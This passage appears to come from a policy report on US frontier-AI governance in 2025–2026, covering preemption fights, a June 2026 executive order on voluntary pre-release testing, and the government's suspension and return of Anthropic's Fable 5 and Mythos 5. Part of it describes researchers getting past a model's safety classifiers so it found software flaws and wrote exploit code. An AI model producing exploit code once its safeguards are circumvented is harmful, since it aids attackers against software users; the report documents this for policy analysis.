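All four companies appealed to competition but drew different conclusions from it. OpenAI warned that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Anthropic reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of Anthropic's test questions on biological weapons, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic.

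In the law review article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's and Google's submissions as examples of the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

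He answers the first point by noting that the performance gap between leading US and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. He answers the third by listing dangers that grow without rules, including cyberattacks in the near term, wider access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. He thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

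Abiri's evidence on the gap can support the opposite conclusion. If the United States leads by only two percent, officials may fear that even a short delay would end that lead. A lead of a few months can also be useful if, for example, defenders use it to fix software before attackers get a comparable model. His argument that regulation costs little relies heavily on studies of environmental rules, and developing an AI model is very different from running a power station.

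The competition argument is weaker against testing before release than against other rules. A 30-day review delays the sale of a finished model, but the company can keep developing the next one, so the country's technical lead need not shrink. The delay mainly hurts the company's revenue and customers waiting for the model. A long review could still slow research indirectly, since companies use sales to pay for computing power and learn from how people use their models.

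Abiri does not measure whether the companies' rhetoric changed officials' minds. Vance had used similar arguments a month before the submissions, and the White House introduced *America's AI Action Plan* by declaring that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance". The companies were probably repeating the administration's own reasoning. OpenAI also claimed that the race would be "effectively over" without access to copyrighted material, but the plan left copyright out.

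### What studies of public comments find

Companies might still have an advantage over other commenters because they know more about AI. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain control of a rule by supplying more technical material than anyone else can handle. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea in November 2026 by counting the evidence that different groups cite in comments to federal agencies.

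The researchers searched the *Federal Register* for calls for comment on AI and kept 40 that were strongly related to the subject and had led to a published government response. These came from ten agencies and drew 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped supplementary attachments, near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. Businesses submitted 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

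A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. Against documents the researchers had annotated by hand, it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false citations. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Their statistical models adjusted for comment length and for organisations that commented more than once.

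| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 1 (about four citations in a typical comment) |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited laws and court cases more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments while their associations make the legal ones.

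The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. Of the 779 organisations, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and only ten of those were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, a higher share than for universities or civil society groups. That figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers treat it as a question for further study.

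Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. Their finding is useful evidence against a crude version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm agencies with technical references, but much weaker evidence against the version that matters for model releases. The study's business group includes every kind of company that commented, so it shows little about the few that train frontier models. The study may also count a company's own technical report as a website, which would make the company's technical evidence look less serious than it is.

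Citation counts also don't measure how much a single fact matters. Anthropic told the White House that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in abilities relevant to biological weapons, based on its own tests and on exercises with the US and UK institutes. No university could have supplied that information at the time. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Officials may therefore give more weight to one result from a private test than to twenty references to published work.

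The researchers did not study whether the citations affected policy. Many of the 40 calls for comment never led to a binding rule. The researchers also left out calls that agencies never followed up, so they could not see cases in which companies helped to stop an idea altogether. They review computational studies of other agencies' rules, which find at best a weak link between what commenters request and what the final text contains.

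### State laws on model releases

OpenAI and Google asked for preemption because the states had begun to regulate frontier models while Congress had not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to get the state's permission to release a model.

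New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Technology companies had pressed for changes, but Hochul also had her own reasons to avoid conflicting state rules, so the narrower text does not show how much their lobbying achieved.

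California's SB 53 came closer to what a company had requested. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. The final law has a much narrower provision that lets a state office accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of California's. OpenAI welcomed the law as a path towards harmony with federal policy.

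Under OpenAI's original proposal, a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI would have replaced the state requirement that companies publish safety information. CAISI's test results are not public, so outsiders would have known less about newly released models.

### From the moratorium to the December 2025 order

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation on May 22, 2025, as part of a budget bill. OpenAI had asked in March for a "tightly-scoped" framework that dealt with frontier model security. The House version would have covered most state rules on AI, including many unrelated to frontier models. A researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already proposed a moratorium in 2024, before the March submissions.

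The companies disagreed about the moratorium. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that it would be hard to comply with 50 different sets of rules. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Anthropic called it "too blunt an instrument".

Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to states' broadband funding. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, advocates of states' rights and of children's online safety argued that it would harm consumers. The Senate then removed it almost unanimously. The moratorium was broad enough to cover children's safety, which united groups with little interest in frontier models against it. A narrower bill closer to what OpenAI and Google had requested might have done better, though it would have given other technology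 companies less reason to support it.

Three weeks later the White House revived the idea in the Action Plan, as StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump’s AI Action Plan* reported. The plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related money, but leaves states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. CFO Dive noted that the White House did not define which rules were burdensome or which funds were at risk. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union called it "a significant threat" for that reason. An undefined threat can discourage legislators even if no agency withholds money, but California and New York still passed their laws later that year.

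Trump went further in his order of December 11, 2025. Besides setting up the Justice Department task force, he told Commerce to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and to attach conditions to some broadband grants. He also told his advisers to draft a bill that would override state rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed to win in court or persuade Congress.

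### Bills in Congress

The legislative proposals that the White House published on March 20, 2026 included preempting state law. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called them "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", Common Dreams reported. The proposals matched what OpenAI and Google had requested a year earlier. But before publishing them, the administration had already pursued preemption through the budget bill, the Action Plan and the December order, so its own commitment explains the text as well as any company's submission does. The proposals also left out the stronger federal safeguards that Anthropic had, in February, made a condition of any override.

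A discussion draft of federal legislation followed in June, and the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would preempt state rules on incident reporting, one of the main duties in both the California and New York laws, and would give the federal government power to suspend dangerous models. Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, by contrast, companies would have received relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

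| Company | Position in March 2025 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption in exchange for voluntary testing | By autumn 2026, preparing proposals for mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems |
| Anthropic | Federal testing capacity, and a duty to test if evidence justified it | Backed SB 53; wants a statutory power to block unsafe releases and no override without stronger federal rules |
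| Google | Preemption and voluntary evaluations | Reported support for the 2025 moratorium |
| Meta | No export controls on open models | Reported support for the moratorium; election spending in the states against a patchwork of AI laws |

OpenAI changed its position the most. Its offer of binding rules in 2026 suggests that companies had not been dictating federal policy since 2025, because OpenAI would then have had little reason to make the offer. Two of its likely reasons, the delayed release of GPT-5.6 and the prospect of a Democratic Congress, were pressures from politicians.

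Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand, removing the part of the bill most valuable to companies that had sought preemption, but would keep the federal power over releases. Congress had passed neither version by early December. Unless a court strikes down the state laws, a large developer that releases a frontier model in 2027 will have to publish the safety report California requires, even if it has already given the model to federal testers.

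## The June 2026 executive order: the draft, the phone calls and the signed text

Reporters obtained the draft order on frontier models that Trump declined to sign on May 21, 2026, so anyone can compare it with the order he signed on June 2. Officials and people in the industry described the talks in between, nearly all of them anonymously, and Musk and Meta dispute part of what they said.

### How officials drafted the order

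Drafting of the order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model's ability to find software flaws, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments would use. One of two unnamed sources for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) said this work began before Mythos.

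In the last week of April the same office met once with technology and cybersecurity companies and once with trade groups. That week White House officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans under consideration, including a government review of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating, and Axios added that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

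Officials disagreed about whether to make the review compulsory. Some wanted to require it of any lab that sold to the government, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Kahn reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". By May 8, almost two weeks before the planned signing, officials were preparing a draft that did not require government approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026).

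On Tuesday, May 19, the White House began giving industry officials details of the text, as Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Kratsios, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House staff secretary Will Scharf, who were all involved in the drafting, briefed Sacks that week. Sacks told them he could live with the order but wanted a shorter review, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's account. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.

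### The cancelled signing

Sacks began to raise objections on Wednesday night. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a senior White House official who said that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning without telling White House staff and "derailed it". The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it could have been "a blocker" for an industry in which the United States was leading China.

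Unnamed officials told the Washington Post what Sacks had argued and how they had replied. Sacks said that reviews would slow American companies and that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice. He also feared delays to minor updates. The officials answered that the order asked companies to share models for at most 90 days and would not hold up small updates. When Sacks warned that a later administration could abuse the system, they replied that the order would not bind later administrations.

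That last reply does not fully answer Sacks. A later president could ignore the order but would inherit a working system of tests, staff and company habits, which would make compulsory review easier to introduce. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Sacks had accepted on his podcast that month that the dangers of Mythos were real, but had accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using them to build a "permanent new infrastructure in Washington".

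Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that cancelling the order did not keep the government out of releases, because officials could still get access to models privately, on terms that varied from case to case. Kahn cites press reports that support their argument. The White House had reportedly already blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos when no order was in force.

### Who spoke to Trump, and when

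Accounts agree that Sacks helped persuade Trump to cancel, but they disagree about Musk and Zuckerberg. Many reports name all three, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* puts all three conversations before the cancellation. Musk and Meta both denied this, Pigman reported.

| Account | Sacks's conversation | Musk's and Zuckerberg's conversations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
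| Cai and colleagues | Thursday morning | Neither named | Senior White House official and two other people, all unnamed |
| *Silicon override* | Before the decision to postpone | Thursday afternoon, after that decision | One unnamed person for the sequence |
| Axios | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | The same | Unnamed sources |
| Musk | – | His came after Trump had declined to sign | His own post on X |
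| Meta | – | Zuckerberg's came after the cancellation | Company's response to the report |

The Post's article opens by saying that last-minute calls helped persuade Trump, but the one detailed sequence of events it gives is consistent with the denials. Trump postponed the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders. He spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon, then told his staff that the order could not move forward. If this is right, neither Musk nor Zuckerberg caused the cancellation, but they may have helped turn a postponement into something closer to a rejection.

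Semafor's unnamed sources described another route, saying the industry's campaign worked because Musk and others could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk also said he did not know what was in the order, which, if true, makes it unlikely that he lobbied those officials about its details. Meta disputed only when Zuckerberg spoke to Trump, which does not rule out earlier approaches by the company to other officials.

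The evidence for Sacks's call is stronger, because several outlets reported it and one of their sources was a senior official. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. But the officials who described the call had reason to blame him, because otherwise they would have had to admit that they had arranged a ceremony for an order the president did not want. Gold and Holmes reported in *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I* that the White House had already postponed the order several times.

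Some sources said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly planned to send less senior people. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports the same explanation. Poor attendance might explain the postponement, but not why Trump criticised the text or why the review period later shrank.

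### Which companies wanted the order

Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the voluntary system. The week before the planned signing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, told reporters that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government", but he was speaking about cooperation in general. Semafor cites one unnamed person for OpenAI's support for the order itself. Google's position before the signing is less clear. O'Brien reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step after Trump signed it.

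SpaceX and Meta are counted on the other side only because of their chief executives' reported views. SpaceX's xAI had signed an agreement on May 5 letting the Commerce Department test its models, so Musk's company was not refusing government tests altogether.

The order would have changed less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already gave their most capable cyber models to chosen partners first, than for a company that planned to release a powerful model straight to the public. Supporting it could therefore have suited them commercially. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain the split, because the two companies also had direct experience of what such models could do, and a company without a model above the threshold would have had nothing to submit.

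In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government over the previous ten weeks "as it developed the approach reflected in" the June order. The agencies it listed were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, Commerce (including CAISI) and national security agencies. The ten weeks would have begun around April 21, about six weeks before Trump signed the order.

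The dates fit the April briefings, and Anthropic's lobbying report for the same quarter named Commerce and the Treasury for the first time. The company did not describe what it proposed or which of its ideas officials adopted. It also published its account on the day the government lifted export controls on its models, when it had good reason to emphasise cooperation. The account is good evidence that Anthropic had access to officials, but weak evidence that it influenced the text of the order.

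### How the order came back

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal, according to unnamed sources in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that models were growing more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend, and on Monday, June 1, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review. Aides wrote the final wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order that day without a ceremony.

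Bessent also wanted an order because he hoped to explore a similar arrangement with China. WIRED reported that the administration had held back those talks until it settled its policy at home.

If WIRED's sources are right, one group of companies helped to delay the order and another helped to bring it back. The second group's lobbying gets less attention than the calls of May 21. The companies with the strongest cyber models had asked for the order to go ahead, so a researcher who looked only at the cancellation would wrongly conclude that the industry opposed federal testing.

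### What changed between the draft and the order

Axios (2026) and Gizmodo, in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, both published the May draft. Compared line by line with the text in the Federal Register, it differs in two substantive ways, which BGR Group also identified:

- Developers would give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days instead of up to 90.
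- The agencies in charge must consult the Secretary of Commerce, "through" the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body inside the department. The draft named only the NIST director.

The other changes are stylistic, such as "the Federal Government" in place of "the U.S. Government". The clause ruling out a licensing requirement is identical in both versions.

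A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day period, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The May draft already contained all of these except the 30-day period, so Sacks's intervention on May 21 cannot have produced the others. He may have won them during earlier rounds of drafting.

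Some reports also mention a 14-day period, which industry officials had requested in place of 90 days, according to three people who spoke to Cai and colleagues. Gold and Holmes also reported that some AI companies preferred a period such as 14 days. *Trump ai executive order* (2026) cites a New York Times description of the earlier plan as letting companies share models 14 to 90 days before release. That range may come from another version of the plan or combine the government's figure with the industry's. Neither the leaked draft nor the signed order contains a 14-day period or any minimum. The review was shortened by 60 days, compared with the 76 that industry officials reportedly sought.

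Before the draft leaked, industry officials may have won something more important, which was to have the intelligence agencies lead the reviews. One of Politico's unnamed sources said they had pushed for this. The summary that companies received on May 19 gave the NSA the final decision on which models the framework covers, and the draft and the signed order both keep that arrangement. But the intelligence agencies also wanted the job, so industry's request may not have been the cause. Sean Cooksey of BGR Group, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, also reported that the industry disliked having the government set the standard for covered models at all.

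### What section 3 provides

Section 3, on model releases, gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to set up two things in consultation with White House offices and the Commerce Department.

Section 3(a) calls for the classified benchmarks that determine which models are covered. These benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had modest hacking ability would not be covered.

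Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

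The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not to the public. O'Brien, WIRED and many others wrongly described the period as coming before public release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, points out that public release typically follows release to partners, so the public can wait longer than 30 days.

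If a developer gives a model to the government on September 1 and uses the full period, its partners receive it on October 1. The order sets no limit on the partners' phase. If they need two months to find and fix flaws in their software, the public gets the model on December 1, rather than on October 1 as the mistaken reading implies.

Government access delays the point at which banks and browser maintainers can start using a model to repair their systems, and under the May draft that delay could have lasted up to 90 days. A shorter review therefore has a security argument in its favour as well as a commercial one, provided that 30 days are enough for government testers to find what they are looking for. The Congressional Research Service lists a review too short to identify risks among the scheme's possible gaps, along with developers declining to take part and a threshold that covers too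 few models.

Section 3(c), the clause against licensing, addresses Sacks's main fear on paper, but it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any power that an agency already has by law. Commerce could therefore use export controls against Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that companies can enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced into the voluntary framework could not sue under section 3(c).

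### Explaining the result

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats the delay and the shorter review as further signs that technology executives have "astonishing sway" over the executive branch. The sequence of events supports this view of the delay, because staff had already sent the invitations when Trump cancelled the signing, within hours of Sacks's call. Without the call he would probably have signed the 90-day version that afternoon, although the earlier postponements make that less certain.

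Cooksey saw only a "minor win" for the industry. He said Sacks may have won the delay but lost overall "when practically the same document was signed anyway". A comparison of the two texts supports his view. Officials kept the classified threshold, the NSA's decision and the government's part in choosing partners, and Sacks's fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory applied as much to the signed order as to the draft. WIRED also called the signing a victory for Wiles.

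One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". His remarks to reporters fit that, and it would mean that Sacks merely gave him a reason to do what he already wanted. But Trump signed nearly the same order twelve days later, which he would not have done if he had objected to the whole idea. By then the review was shorter and he believed that the industry accepted it. His dislike of regulation probably made him easy to persuade on May 21, while the companies' agreement mattered more on June 1.

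Rivalry between agencies explains parts of the text that lobbying does not. Kahn reports that Commerce wanted to keep its lead in testing models through CAISI, that the intelligence agencies wanted that role, and that Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos. The added reference to the Secretary of Commerce looks like a small concession in that contest, since the consultation still reaches NIST, and it is hard to see what any AI company would gain from the addition. The Treasury also kept the lead role in the clearinghouse for software flaws, although a technology industry source had told Axios that the department's expertise in the area was unclear. CSIS suggests that the 30-day period was a compromise between officials worried about cyberattacks and others who sympathised with the industry.

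The cut from 90 days to 30 may have had little effect on releases. Most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and CSIS doubted that the order would change how they dealt with the government. Both figures are also maximums in a voluntary scheme. Under the May draft, a developer could have offered the government 30 days or none, and under the signed order, officials can still ask for more than 30.

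## The recall and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the June order. Officials had until August to set up the order's testing framework, so the models had no formal review to pass. The Commerce directive took them offline three days after the release, but both were back by July 1. Several companies contacted senior officials just before the shutdown, and Anthropic negotiated with officials until the models returned, so the case is a useful test of what such contacts achieve.

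### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe enough for the public largely because of its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like help with hacking. When they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to stop many requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped the company's staff attack these safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Nobody found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but the company expected people to find narrower ones.

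Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved 111 organisations for the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

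Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also develops its own AI models. Within two days of the launch, its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past part of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The most detailed account of how this reached the cabinet comes from two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. According to them, Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) also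 names Bessent as the official who heard from Jassy.

At least five other companies contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which did not name them. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). If so, Amazon was at least partly responding to a request. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations.

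### The directive of June 12

At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei realised the company would have to take the models offline and called Lutnick back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

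Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications. Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

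The directive applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer working for Anthropic on a temporary visa would have needed a licence, just as a customer in Toronto would. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off access for everyone. Export controls do not normally restrict which products Americans may use at home. Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that officials knew the directive would cut off Americans too.

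Lawyers questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three BIS advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 said remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

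Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a defence Commerce might offer, that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because foreign labs can copy some of its abilities through distillation. But BIS has previously said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

A lawsuit that might have settled the point ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to overturn the directive, claiming "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned. Commerce can therefore use the same theory again without a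 court having ruled on it.

### Two accounts of June 12

A senior official blamed the directive on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, gave the fullest version of the administration's case on X the next day. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports another reason, citing a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic and people close to it disputed most of this.

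| Point in dispute | Anthropic's side | Administration's side |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before launch | It told officials about the release several times and nobody objected | Officials had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June order |
| What the weakness exposed | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do | The full cyber abilities of the stronger model |
| Anthropic's response | It was in touch within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything | Amodei said the risk was not serious and refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model |
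| Chinese access | Officials never raised it | It was part of the reason for the controls |

More public evidence supports Anthropic's account of the weakness. Anthropic reported that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws Amazon had found, and that every model it tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon report that Anthropic gave her and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Other security specialists wrote an open letter saying that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

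Officials did not publish their own tests, so outsiders cannot check the claim that the weakness exposed the model's full abilities. Anthropic's comparison covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it would not cover anything worse that one of the other five companies may have found.

The accounts of Amodei's behaviour are easier to reconcile. He argued on the phone that the problem was narrow, and Anthropic took the models down only after the letter arrived. Officials who wanted an immediate withdrawal could fairly call that a refusal, but Anthropic could fairly say it had never declined to repair the filters.

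The claim about China rests on one unnamed source, and Albergotti reported that it was unclear how the White House had learned of the suspected access. But Chinese access would fit the legal grounds Commerce chose better than a jailbreak does. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China, and his later letter to Anthropic discussed "diversion risks" (the risk that a product reaches someone who should not have it), according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

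Anthropic also objected that the government had not followed a transparent process, and several politicians who favour some control over releases agreed. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be justified, but only with clear rules and consistent standards. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

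### Punishment or precaution

Some observers suspected that the administration was using the jailbreak to punish Anthropic or make it more obedient. The company had already fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, Nolan reported. Commerce acted only against Anthropic, although Jassy had expressed concern about every leading model. Officials also said that Anthropic's conduct had damaged their trust, so they were reacting to more than the technical finding.

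Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. Two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. None of the commitments that Anthropic is known to have made in exchange for the return of its models concerns military uses. If officials had been seeking a concession on military uses, one would expect such a commitment.

Officials had reasons for caution apart from any grudge. Anthropic itself had described the hacking skills of Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the general public, and Fable 5 relied on safeguards to keep users from accessing them. On June 12, officials knew that researchers had bypassed part of those safeguards within days, but not how much further the next attempt might go. Waiting could let attackers do irreversible damage, while acting unnecessarily would deprive customers of a product for a while.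 An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, which would make a similar gap in their filters less serious. Anthropic replied that the reported technique did not give access to any Mythos-level ability.

This reasoning supports a short pause better than a 19-day shutdown, and it does not explain why Commerce included Mythos 5. Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners, for whom it had already lifted some of the safeguards that the jailbreak bypassed. The earlier quarrel over which organisations had access to Mythos explains its inclusion better. The available evidence suggests that officials were worried about security and acted more harshly because they distrusted Anthropic, but the government's unpublished tests could change that judgement.

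### Negotiating the return

Amodei spent the weekend of June 13 trying unsuccessfully to persuade officials to reverse the decision. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday and met officials almost every day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more, a US official told Axios.

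Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took a larger role in the talks as they became more technical. He met Lutnick and spoke several times to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. People familiar with the talks said that Amodei's hands-off role had reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). One of Axios's sources denied that anyone had replaced Amodei and said that Brown was valuable because he went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists.

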